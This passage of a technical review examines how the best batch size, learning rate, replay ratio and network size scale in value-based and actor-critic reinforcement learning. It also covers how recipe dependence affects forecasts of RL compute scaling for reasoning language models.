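Language-model studies need these controls because the model already has abilities before reinforcement learning starts. In classical deep reinforcement learning, a small network usually starts from random weights and learns to play a game or move a simulated robot. Each run takes little compute, so researchers can sweep several settings together and fit rules for how the best values change. Two studies from 2025 did this for value-based methods, in which an agent learns to predict future reward and uses those predictions to choose actions.

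### Learning from stored experience

At each step, the agent stores the current state s, its action a, the reward r and the next state s′ in a replay buffer. Training draws random batches from this buffer and makes the network's predictions agree with one another. Suppose the network predicts 10 points from one state, and the agent then earns 1 point and reaches a state from which the network predicts 12. Training then raises the first prediction towards 13.

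More exactly, each update reduces the average over the batch of

$$\big(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the predicted future reward after action a in state s, and a′ is the action that the agent would now choose in s′. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count less. $\bar Q$ is the target network, a copy of $Q_\theta$ that follows it with a delay. The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and $r+\gamma\bar Q$ is the target. Because the target is partly a prediction, the network's mistakes can enter its own training signal.

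The replay buffer lets the agent learn from the same step of experience many times. The updates-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of gradient updates per new step. At σ = 8 the agent makes eight updates after every step, and at σ = 0.25 it makes one update after every four steps. A higher σ extracts more learning from each step but takes more computation. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, which collects steps slowly, but usually wasteful with a fast simulator.

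### How the best settings change with σ

In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) studied 12 simulated control tasks with three algorithms. On four OpenAI Gym tasks, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method, with a network of about 150,000 parameters. On seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks, they used BRO, which has a more modern network of about 5 million parameters. On the last task, from Isaac Gym, they used an algorithm built for running many simulations at once.

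They swept batch size and learning rate at several values of σ and found that the best value of each falls as a power law:

$$b^*(\sigma)=b_1\,\sigma^{-u},\qquad \eta^*(\sigma)=\eta_1\,\sigma^{-w}$$

Here $b_1$ and $\eta_1$ are the best batch size and learning rate at σ = 1. They differ between tasks, but all tasks in a benchmark share the exponents u and w. On the Control Suite, u is 0.47 and w is 0.26, so raising σ from 1 to 8 reduces the best batch size to 38% of $b_1$ and the best learning rate to 58% of $\eta_1$. On OpenAI Gym, the exponents are 0.33 and 0.30, and the same increase in σ roughly halves both.

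In value-based methods, Rybkin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the best batch size and the best learning rate, so they could sweep the two separately. In reinforcement learning of language models, by contrast, Li and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Rybkin and colleagues also found that the critical batch size estimated from gradient noise had little relation to the batch size that worked best, so something other than gradient noise must limit the batch size.

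### Trading compute for data

With batch size and learning rate set by these rules, the number of steps an agent needs to reach a given score follows

$$D(\sigma)=D_{\min}\left[1+\left(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}\right)^{c}\right]$$

$D_{\min}$ is the number of steps the task requires however many updates the agent makes, and $\sigma_0$ is the ratio at which the agent needs twice that minimum. The fit gives $\sigma_0$ = 0.45 and c = 0.74 for the Control Suite, and 4.02 and 0.69 for OpenAI Gym. The compute is

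$$C(\sigma)\approx 10\,N\,b^*(\sigma)\,\sigma\,D(\sigma)$$

for a network with N parameters. The factor of 10 covers three forward passes and one backward pass for each example. For cheetah-run, a Control Suite task in which a simulated animal learns to run, the published batch sizes and the fitted curve give these values, with data and compute relative to σ = 1:

| σ | Batch size | Data needed | Compute needed |
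|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,088 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 560 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 208 | 0.72 | 2.14 |

Raising σ from 1 to 8 reduces the data needed by 28% but takes 2.1 times the compute. On OpenAI Gym, the same change reduces the data needed by 55% and takes 1.8 times the compute. Shrinking the batch limits the extra compute. At a constant batch size of 560, σ = 8 would take 5.8 times the compute even if the larger batch did no harm.

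Lowering σ reduces compute only up to a point, because at lower values the agent needs so much more experience that the total number of updates no longer falls quickly. On the fitted Control Suite curve, compute is lowest at a σ of about 0.13, just below the tested range.

To test the data formula, Rybkin and colleagues fitted it without the two values of σ that needed the most data, or the two that needed the most compute, and then predicted the results at those values. They also fitted the best σ as a function of a total budget for data and compute, leaving out the two largest budgets. They report that the predictions were reliable, but show this with plots instead of error percentages. They tested the batch-size and learning-rate rules only a factor of two beyond each end of the fitted range, fitting on σ = 1–8 and testing at σ = 0.5 and 16.

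These formulas all describe how soon an agent reaches a fixed score, and none estimates a ceiling. Before fitting, the researchers replaced each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls. This reduces noise in the time at which a run first reaches the target, but it hides any later decline. A high σ could therefore look efficient by this measure yet produce a worse agent in a longer run.

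### Why more updates call for smaller steps

Rybkin and colleagues explain each rule separately, and they attribute the batch-size rule to overfitting. Each update draws b records and the agent makes σ updates per step, so training uses every record about σb times. For cheetah-run, that is 560 times at σ = 1 and 1,664 at σ = 8, even with the smaller batch that the rule prescribes. With a constant batch, it would be 4,480 at σ = 8. With this much reuse, the network can fit the buffer closely while its predictions get worse for the states that the current policy visits.

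They measured this by comparing the TD error on random records from the buffer with the error on the 16 newest ones. The gap grew as σ increased and shrank as the batch size decreased.

The learning-rate rule is meant to limit loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to fit new targets after many updates. Targets keep changing as the agent improves, so a network that can no longer adapt stops learning. Earlier research linked loss of plasticity to large weights, and in these experiments the weights grew with both σ and the learning rate. A lower rate partly offsets the effect of the additional updates.

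The evidence for both explanations is correlational. Rybkin and colleagues plot the relationships for three tasks and acknowledge that these relationships are not perfectly predictable. The power laws could still be useful even if the explanations are wrong, because they were fitted directly to the best settings.

### Why large batches hurt small networks

Those rules hold network size constant. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues varied it together with σ and the batch size in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025). They ran the full three-way sweep on four simulated humanoid tasks, using BRO, four values of σ from 1 to 8, and networks whose widest layers had 128 to 2,048 units. For 13 other tasks, they reused earlier results, all with a batch size of 128.

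Larger batches lowered the TD error on the training data for every network size. On held-out experience, the error of small networks stopped falling or rose as the batch grew, while large networks kept improving up to a much larger batch size. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, larger networks are usually more likely to memorise their training data.

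In their explanation, a small network has to use the same features for many states, so an update that improves its prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others. Those changes then reach the targets through the target network. A large batch does more damage because it follows bad targets more accurately than a small batch, whose updates are noisier.

They tested this with a passive critic, a second network that learns to match the main network's targets but never produces targets itself. When the main network had a width of 512, even a passive critic of width 2,048 had a high error on held-out data. When the main network had a width of 2,048, passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 did well. The test is stronger evidence than a correlation because it varies the learner's capacity separately from the quality of the targets.

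The best batch size in their fits is

$$b^*(\sigma,N)=\frac{k}{\sigma^{u}\,(1+m\,N^{-v})}$$

where k, m, u and v are positive constants for each task. At a constant N this is the earlier power law in σ. At a constant σ the best batch grows with the network and levels off at $k/\sigma^u$. Because the formula is a product of one factor for σ and one for N, a team can measure the two effects in separate sweeps.

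### From σ and size to a batch

For humanoid-stand, in which a simulated humanoid learns to stand up, the constants are k = 1,160, u = 0.49, m = 277 and v = 0.38. Take σ = 8 and a network of 4.92 million parameters, the size that Rybkin and colleagues used:

$$8^{0.49}\approx 2.77,\qquad 1+277\times(4.92\times10^6)^{-0.38}\approx 1.79$$

$$b^*\approx\frac{1160}{2.77\times1.79}\approx 234$$

The earlier rule gives 176 for the same task and σ. The two values differ by a third, which is reasonable agreement because Fu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a best batch size at around 50%.

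The constants do not carry over to other tasks. These are the best batch sizes that the four fits give at σ = 1:

| Task | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, crawling | 140 | 900 | 1,580 |
| Humanoid, walking between poles | 630 | 720 | 820 |
| Humanoid, standing (HumanoidBench) | 1,450 | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| Humanoid, standing up (Control Suite) | 470 | 720 | 930 |

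Model size strongly affects the best batch size for crawling but has very little effect for the task with poles. For standing in HumanoidBench, the exponent v is 12.7, so the formula predicts that the best batch size rises from about 30 at half a million parameters to 1,450 at one million. That sweep included only four network widths, so such an extreme exponent probably means that the data can't determine the shape of the curve.

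The formula's predictions differ from the measured best batch size by 48.9% on average over the four tasks, compared with 55.1% for a plain power law in σ and N, so the evidence for the levelling off is only modest. Fu and colleagues consider these errors mostly harmless because many batch sizes work about equally well. A batch two to four times too large raised the data requirement by 18% on average, and one eight to sixteen times too small raised it by 52%.

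In another test, using one batch size for all compute budgets raised the data requirement by only 3% on average. This result may understate how much tuning matters, because the researchers raised σ and N together as the budget grew, and these have opposite effects on the best batch size.

Choosing the wrong mix of σ and N increased the data requirement more. At compute budgets outside the range used for the fit, putting all the extra compute into σ required 26% more data than the recommended mix, and putting it all into a larger network required 11% more. The data formula, extended with a term for network size, had an average error of 10% on the settings used to fit it, 15% on settings between those, and 18% on settings beyond them.

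The best combination of σ and N is much less predictable. The paper's main text gives power laws for the best value of each at a given budget, as Rybkin and colleagues did for σ alone. But both values are described in an appendix as fundamentally unpredictable in this setting, after at least 50 repeats of each combination on the crawling task. Total data and compute were still predictable because many combinations give nearly the same result.

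### A default learning rate that is hard to beat

Fu and colleagues kept the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in their main experiments and checked that choice in separate sweeps. The best learning rate correlated with model size (−0.75), σ (−0.46) and batch size (+0.42). The batch-size correlation conflicts with the near-zero one in the earlier study, but the fitted exponents for batch size are still below the square-root rule's 0.5, at 0.37 on one task and 0.27 on another.

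These correlations reflect small changes in the best learning rate. The sweep included four rates between 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the best was always 2 × 10⁻⁴ or 3 × 10⁻⁴. Rates up to 1.5 times the best one required only 3% more data. When the researchers retuned the rate for the recommended combinations of σ, size and batch, data efficiency stayed within about 5% of the default's on all four tasks. Larger errors had a greater effect. A rate 1.5 to 2 times the best required 18% more data, and one less than half the best required 39% more.

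The default probably suits these tasks and networks more than value-based learning in general. For SAC on OpenAI Gym, Rybkin and colleagues' rule gives a best learning rate at σ = 1 of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for a simulated ant and 1.9 × 10⁻³ for a simulated cheetah. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would be about twice the best rate for the ant and about a sixth of the best rate for the cheetah.

### Reusing one set of values for every σ

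Researchers often tune an agent at one value of σ and reuse those settings at other values. Rybkin and colleagues compared this practice with their rules on the four OpenAI Gym tasks. The reused settings were tuned at σ = 2 according to the main text, but at σ = 1 according to an appendix. Agents that followed the rules needed less data at the other values of σ, and their advantage was larger at high σ. A curve measured with reused settings therefore makes additional updates look less useful than they are.

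Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of the size of this error. On cheetah-run, the best batch and learning rate for σ = 1 are 2.7 and 1.7 times too large at σ = 8. According to Fu and colleagues' averages, errors of that size each raise the data requirement by 18%. If the penalties multiply, the result is:

| Settings at σ = 8 | Data needed, relative to σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Batch and learning rate follow the rules | 0.72 |
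| Batch stays at its σ = 1 value | 0.85 |
| Batch and learning rate both stay | 1.00 |

If both settings stayed the same, the agent would make eight times as many updates without needing any less data. The averages come from other tasks and the penalties may overlap, so the true loss could be smaller. But a team that saw this flat curve could easily conclude that a higher σ doesn't help, when the problem was the settings it had carried over.

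### Later tests

More recent experiments mostly confirm that large batches can harm TD learning. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) found that adding more independent records to each batch didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt. Their networks had a width of 512, within the range where Fu and colleagues saw overfitting.

*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Two TD-based methods scored at most 4.9% on two maze tasks with a batch of 2,048, and zero with 4,096. The paper's own method, which doesn't use TD learning, kept at least 92% of its small-batch success at every larger size and usually improved. This fits the view that the targets cause the damage. But only the batch size changed, so the TD methods might have done better with retuning.

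Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, tested larger networks on ten Atari games. Raising a fixed batch from 4,096 to 16,384 lowered the score in seven games for a network with 10 added layers and in six for one with 20. Park concludes that large fixed batches hurt networks of every size, but the results for the largest network are mixed and come from three runs per setting. A batch that grew from 2,048 to 16,384 as the agent's behaviour settled beat the default in eight games for the network with 10 added layers and in nine for the one with 20. If this holds up, the best fixed batch size is a compromise between what works early in a run and what works late.

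But Park's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. The algorithm, PQN, has no replay buffer and makes a fixed number of updates on each batch of new experience, so quadrupling the batch size also cuts σ to a quarter. Under Rybkin and colleagues' rules, a cut of that size in σ calls for a batch only 1.6 to 1.9 times as large.

Low σ may also explain why large batches work well in some robotics research. Parallel simulators produce many new steps for each update, so σ is low. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites FastTD3, which performs competitively on humanoid tasks with parallel simulation and large batches. Rybkin and colleagues tested batches of up to 8,192 in their Isaac Gym experiments, where σ was at most 1/1,024.

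The benefit of a larger network depends on its design. BRO has features that keep large networks stable, as does SimbaV2, a second architecture that Fu and colleagues tried on two tasks. *TQL* (2026) enlarged the networks of three earlier methods without adding such features, and performance fell by an average of 10.6% from the smallest network to the largest. Its own transformer, which prevents a failure of the attention layers, gained 43%. High σ can still make newer methods unstable. In *ANCHOR* (2026), σ = 16 and a batch size of 1,024 each made learning less stable on one of three tasks.

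Other kinds of reinforcement learning may need different rules. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which used an actor-critic method, the best batch size grew with training compute while the best learning rate stayed roughly constant.

None of the rules helps when an agent never reaches the target score. Ordinary one-step TD learning never succeeded on the longest maze task Abraham and colleagues tried, which can take a simulated humanoid thousands of steps. Although the task's rewards were never above zero, the average predicted value became positive and then grew very large in 14 of 15 runs. Adding penalties for predictions that contradict the rewards along a recorded path raised the success rate to 75.7%. The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* asks whether one-step TD learning has had any real-world success on the scale of AlphaGo or language models, and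 offers no example. The fits of Fu and colleagues cover networks of up to about 200 million parameters, all trained in simulation.

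## Classical deep reinforcement learning: rules for actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods such as PPO train an actor, which assigns a probability to each possible action, alongside a critic, which predicts future reward. Training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic predicted and less probable when it turns out worse. Unlike value-based agents, these methods learn mostly from fresh experience and then discard it, so the main settings to scale are batch size, learning rate and network size. Researchers usually get a larger batch by running more copies of the game in parallel.

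### Scores that rise unevenly

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) trained agents on several video games and a toy task, using PPO and a closely related algorithm. It found that average reward often rises too unevenly to fit a simple curve. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The learning curve is therefore uneven even if the agent's skill improves steadily.

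Their solution was to measure performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach the same average reward. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10¹⁵ operations, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, however much compute its own training took. This measure, I, follows

$$I^{-c}=\left(\frac{N_1}{N}\right)^{u}+\left(\frac{E_1}{E}\right)^{v}$$

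where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience and the other symbols are positive fitted constants. With compute proportional to NE, the best model size grows as compute to the power v/(u + v). For StarPilot this exponent was 0.65 in easy mode and 0.54 in hard mode.

The learning rate was by far the most important setting to tune. Hilton and colleagues tuned it at one network size and scaled it in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so the learning rate falls by a factor of about 4.8 across the 512-fold range of parameter counts they describe for these games. In Dota 2, a battle game, they tuned the rate separately at each size and found roughly the same rule.

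They were less careful with run length. For smaller budgets, they used checkpoints from longer runs instead of training a separate run for each budget with its own learning-rate schedule. To reduce the resulting error, they increased the batch size during training on a schedule that suited many budgets, but they still consider their exponents uncertain. Intrinsic performance also can't predict a score that no agent has reached, because nobody knows how much compute that score requires.

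### Fitting the settings before the curve

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses both problems. It uses A2C, a simple actor-critic algorithm that goes back to *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), to train agents on StarPilot and Craftax. Craftax is a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues designed to be hard for existing methods (*Craftax*, 2024). It has nine randomly generated floors and 65 achievements, and scores are percentages of the maximum reward of 226 points.

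In stage one, the researchers chose seven compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations. At each budget they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four model sizes, for a total of 196 combinations. Chance often decides which combination scores highest, so they repeated the runs with different random seeds, resampled the seeds 1,000 times and recorded the best-scoring batch size and learning rate each time. They then fitted power laws to all of these recorded settings instead of to a single best one.

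In stage two, they used these laws to set the batch size and learning rate, and varied only the model size at six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations. They trained ten agents for each combination of size and budget. A parabola through the results at each budget gave the best size, and a power law described how that size grows with compute. These are the fitted exponents and the changes they imply when compute grows 100-fold:

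| Setting | StarPilot exponent | Change | Craftax exponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.39 | × 6.0 | 0.26 | × 3.3 |
| Learning rate | −0.023 | −10% | −0.082 | −31% |
| Model size, in operations per frame | 0.44 | × 7.6 | 0.43 | × 7.2 |

Zheng and colleagues' size exponent for StarPilot is lower than either of Hilton's. Their learning-rate schedule may be the cause, since they trained a separate run for each budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, and correcting the schedule also lowered the exponent in the pretraining dispute. But they also used a different algorithm and performance measure, which could explain the difference instead.

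To test the laws for batch size and learning rate, the researchers fitted them on budgets up to 10¹⁶ and predicted the best settings at 10¹⁷. In StarPilot the predicted settings gave an average reward of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the sweep. In Craftax they gave 63.5, compared with 64.8.

Stage two used the same learning rate for all model sizes at a given budget, although wider networks need lower rates under Hilton's rule. The StarPilot networks at 10¹⁸ operations differed in width by a factor of 2.5, so under that rule their learning rates should have differed by a factor of 1.6. The parabola may therefore be biased towards whichever size the shared rate suited best, and this test can't detect that bias.

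### A learning-rate exponent that changes sign

The learning-rate exponent for Craftax is slightly positive in the study's text but −0.082 in its table of fitted values. The difference almost certainly comes from the fitting range. The text refers to the fit on budgets up to 10¹⁶, which the researchers used for the test at 10¹⁷, while the table lists values from a later fit that included the 10¹⁷ results. The learning rates they used in stage two match the negative exponent.

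An exponent that changes sign when the range grows tenfold is nearly undetermined. Neighbouring learning rates in the sweep differed by a factor of 1.41, so the 31% fall over a 100-fold rise in compute is about one grid step, and the 10% fall in StarPilot is much less than one. The safer conclusion is that the best learning rate hardly changes when the batch grows as prescribed. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) similarly found that PPO's default learning rate generally remained best with more parallel games.

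Zheng and colleagues note that a nearly constant learning rate contradicts the common view that longer training needs a lower one, but accounting for batch size largely removes the contradiction. Under the square-root rule, the larger batches alone would have raised the best rate by a factor of 2.5 in StarPilot and 1.8 in Craftax. The rate fell slightly instead, so η/√b dropped to 37% of its earlier value in StarPilot and 38% in Craftax. The networks also grew, and Hilton's width rule would account for about half of that drop on a logarithmic scale. Longer training may account for the rest.

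### Steps that are too long for a long run

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that long runs need smaller steps. The researchers varied how far PPO's policy moves between one round of data collection and the next, either by changing the clipping limit or by holding the policy close to an older or more recent version of itself. On a walking task with 512 robot bodies, large moves led to an early plateau and small ones to slow learning. The best move size shrank as the training budget grew.

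They also restarted agents from checkpoints on the low plateau and held them closer to an older policy. The agents immediately began learning again and reached the level of agents trained this way from the start. Loosening the constraint on a good agent made it fall to the lower plateau. This is much stronger evidence about a ceiling than a fitted curve, because changing one setting moved the same agent between the two levels. Retuning the learning rate didn't rescue runs whose policy changes were far too large, so a learning-rate sweep alone would have missed the problem.

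Running more games in parallel gives each update more data and makes the policy change less often. In Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks, performance with the standard set-up levelled off within ten billion steps and then got worse. With 512 times as many parallel games, over a million, performance was still rising after a trillion steps. This resembles the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found with a larger batch. The analysis covers only tasks with frequent rewards.

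Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size (the number of examples used for one optimiser step) the same and taking more steps per round. On a set of robotics tasks, they reduced PPO's minibatch size from about 98,000 examples to the usual 16,384. PPO improved substantially and closed part of the gap to SAPG, a newer method that had looked much better in the original comparison.

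### Elo in a game for one player

To predict performance at larger budgets, Zheng and colleagues replaced average reward with Elo, the rating system used in chess. If one player's rating is Δ points above another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that ratings in the board game Hex rise by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, until play is perfect. StarPilot and Craftax have no opponents, so the researchers compared every pair of agents on the same 1,024 reserved game worlds. The agent with the higher reward in a world wins it, and a tie counts as half a win for each. They fitted ratings to the win rates and set a random player's rating to zero.

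A win by one point counts as much as a win by ten, so the bonus for finishing a StarPilot level no longer makes the curve jump. Ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute should therefore win about 80% of StarPilot worlds and 78% of Craftax worlds. Straight lines fitted to average reward extrapolated much worse, and in Craftax they didn't fit the original data either. The researchers didn't try a sigmoid with a ceiling, though, so a better curve might still predict average reward.

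Jones points out that Elo assumes consistent rankings, so it fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings can also depend on which players are in the pool. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) checked for this by rating its agents only through matches against separate game-solving programs, and the exponent for model size barely changed. Zheng and colleagues rated their agents only against one another and a random player, and they acknowledge that such ratings are weak evidence of what an agent can do.

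### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

The researchers fitted the laws for size and rating on budgets up to 10¹⁷ operations and tested them at 10¹⁸. The predicted best size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The StarPilot error mattered little, since the predicted size's win rate would be only about one percentage point below that of the best size. The researchers then trained one size per game for 10¹⁹ operations, with ten random seeds.

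| Elo rating | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best at 10¹⁸ | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted at 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Achieved at 10¹⁹ | 1,312 | 2,186 |

Both predictions at 10¹⁹ were about 80 points too high, equivalent to 11 percentage points in win rate. The shortfall in Craftax is more worrying than it looks because the prediction at 10¹⁸ was too low. Agents of the predicted size gained only 123 points between the two budgets, just over half the 224 implied by the line. Craftax may be getting harder for these agents, or the extrapolated batch size and learning rate may no longer suit them. The researchers didn't vary the settings at 10¹⁹, so we can't tell whether the curve is flattening or the settings were poorly tuned.

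The Craftax agent still scored 54.0% of the maximum reward, a record when the study appeared in October 2026. The previous best was 20.6%, from Gautier Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, which trained on 4 billion frames, while the Craftax agent trained on 135 billion. More data alone may not explain the gain, since Matthews and colleagues found that extending a PPO agent's training from one billion to ten billion steps barely helped. But the study had no run at 10¹⁹ operations that kept the small-budget settings, so we can't tell how much the scaling rules contributed.

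### Where the best model gets smaller

The smooth trend in Craftax doesn't hold at low compute, where the best model size shrank over part of the range as compute grew. Of two models, the larger did better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again by 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that a rule of the game is responsible. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before going down to the next. On the top floor, the way down is already open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. Agents first learned to fight, which earned small rewards. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, they learned to enter the dungeon, which earned larger rewards, and stopped fighting. An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network to hold both. A smaller network also processes more frames with the same compute, which would give it the advantage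 during the switch.

The agents' success rates confirm the switch. Similarly, Matthews and colleagues had found that stronger agents defeated fewer zombies as they spent more time underground. Neither result shows that the switch caused the reversal between model sizes. A direct test would be to lock the way down from the top floor until the agent has defeated eight enemies. If the switch caused the reversal, the larger model should then stay ahead.

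The researchers compare the pattern to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes as a cause of plateaus. It occurs when two skills compete within a shared network and the agent's own behaviour determines its training data. In the paper's simplest example, if J is the chance of choosing the rewarded action, the learning signal is proportional to J(1 − J) in reinforcement learning and to 1 − J in supervised learning. At J = 0.01, the signal is 100 times weaker in reinforcement learning, because the agent tries the rewarded action only 1% of the time. One skill can therefore suppress another until the agent has mastered the first, and the second then recovers very slowly.

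The simple example only partly matches Craftax. Its agent eventually learns both skills, whereas the Craftax agents stopped fighting because they could earn more reward without it. In both cases, the scaling pattern depends on the game's rules and rewards as well as on the algorithm, which is why Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law. They had to exclude the 10¹⁴ budget from the Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate, and a similar change in behavior at a much larger budget could break a law that had held until then.

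### What language-model studies could borrow

Fitting the settings first would make language-model curves, such as those of Khatri and colleagues or Tan and colleagues, depend less on a single default learning rate. Even a small version of the two-stage design would keep its most useful features: separate runs for each budget, fits to all competitive settings instead of only the best one, and a larger budget held back to test the rules.

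The obstacle is compute. Even with one seed per combination, the StarPilot sweep would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost three times as much as one of the final runs it was meant to guide. In the set-up of Khatri and colleagues, the curve doesn't apply to the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so useful budgets would have to extend well past that point. Testing every combination of three learning rates and three batch sizes at budgets of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours would take 126,000 GPU-hours, nearly a third of their whole study. A smaller language model would make the sweep feasible, but the rules would then have to carry over to a larger model, and a team would need at least a few runs at the larger size to check the learning rate.

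## What recipe dependence does to forecasts of reasoning models

Outside forecasters can't run sweeps like these. They work from the few training curves that AI companies publish, usually without knowing the recipe or the amount of compute, and often extend those curves much further than anyone has tested.

### The curves behind the forecasts

The most influential curves come from OpenAI. When the company announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it plotted accuracy on AIME against reinforcement-learning compute in one panel and against inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, in another. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord read the slopes off both panels and found that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from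 about 20% to 80%. A later OpenAI chart covers a thousandfold increase in compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for its successor, o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over the full range.

Ord derived a rule of thumb from these slopes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. To compare this with pretraining, Ord used two estimates, one from Jones's work on board games, that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching the gain from one such step would take about a million times the reinforcement-learning compute.

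Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning used so little compared with pretraining. Once the two are equal, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, Ord's preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more compute. If the two shares were equal at the start, the hundredfold increase would multiply total training compute by about 50.

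*How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research group Epoch AI, had used the same OpenAI charts in May 2025, along with a training curve from DeepSeek-R1. It asks how long reinforcement-learning compute could keep growing tenfold every few months. If the largest training runs used less than 1,000 times as much compute as reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would catch up within about a year. Its compute would then grow only about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute overall, and progress might slow too. If a score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, tenfold growth every four months adds 45 points a year, while fourfold annual growth adds 9.

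Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the model's pass rate on its training problems rises linearly with the logarithm of training steps, as does the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks outside the training data also rises smoothly. Meta calls the gains predictable, but the text gives no ceiling, recipe or numerical forecast.

| Source | Curve | Origin of the curve | Factors of ten in the data | Further factors of ten |
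|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Straight line | o1 and o3 on AIME | 4 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Straight line | o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 4, for o1 and o3 | Up to about 3 |
| Meta | Straight line | Muse Spark | Steps only | No figure |
| Khatri and colleagues | Sigmoid | One 8-billion-parameter model | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The last row, the 100,000 GPU-hour run, is the only one in the table where anyone checked the extrapolation against the run's later scores. That extrapolation covers a doubling of compute.

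### Ten times the compute

The fits that Cheng and colleagues published make it possible to compare the straight line and the sigmoid over a longer range. Matching their fits in steps with those in GPU-hours puts step 200, where the fitted data end, at roughly 3,900 GPU-hours for the run on mathematics alone and 5,000 for the run with coding problems. Their coefficients then give these AIME 2024 scores, in per cent:

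| Compute, relative to step 200 | Maths only, line | Maths only, sigmoid | With coding, line | With coding, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 47 | 45 |
| 2 | 38 | 35 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 | 47 | 36 | 69 | 47 |

The sigmoid and the straight line both describe the data well at step 200, where the measured scores were 33.1% for the run without coding problems and 46.2% for the run with them. At ten times the compute, the two curves differ by 11 points for the first run and 22 for the second. After step 200, the straight line generally fitted the first run better, and the sigmoid generally fitted the second better. If each run kept following its better curve, both would end at 47%. A forecaster who used the straight line for both would predict a 22-point lead for the run with coding problems, and one who used the sigmoid for both would predict an 11-point lead.

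Neither curve is credible much beyond this range. In the run with coding problems, the straight line passes 100% at about 260 times the compute of step 200. The sigmoid's ceiling is 46.6%, less than half a percentage point above the score the model already had, so almost any improvement to the recipe would make that forecast wrong.

The forecast depends as much on the choice of axis as on the choice of curve. If the straight line for the run with coding problems is extended to ten times the steps instead of ten times the GPU-hours, it predicts 79%. Answers got longer during training, so ten times the steps would take roughly 17 to 27 times the GPU-hours.

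Meta also plots its results against training steps. Its training penalised long reasoning, and on tests such as AIME the model's answers first grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again. If answers during training followed the same pattern, the compute per step rose and fell too, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps would bend when plotted against compute.

### A small change in slope

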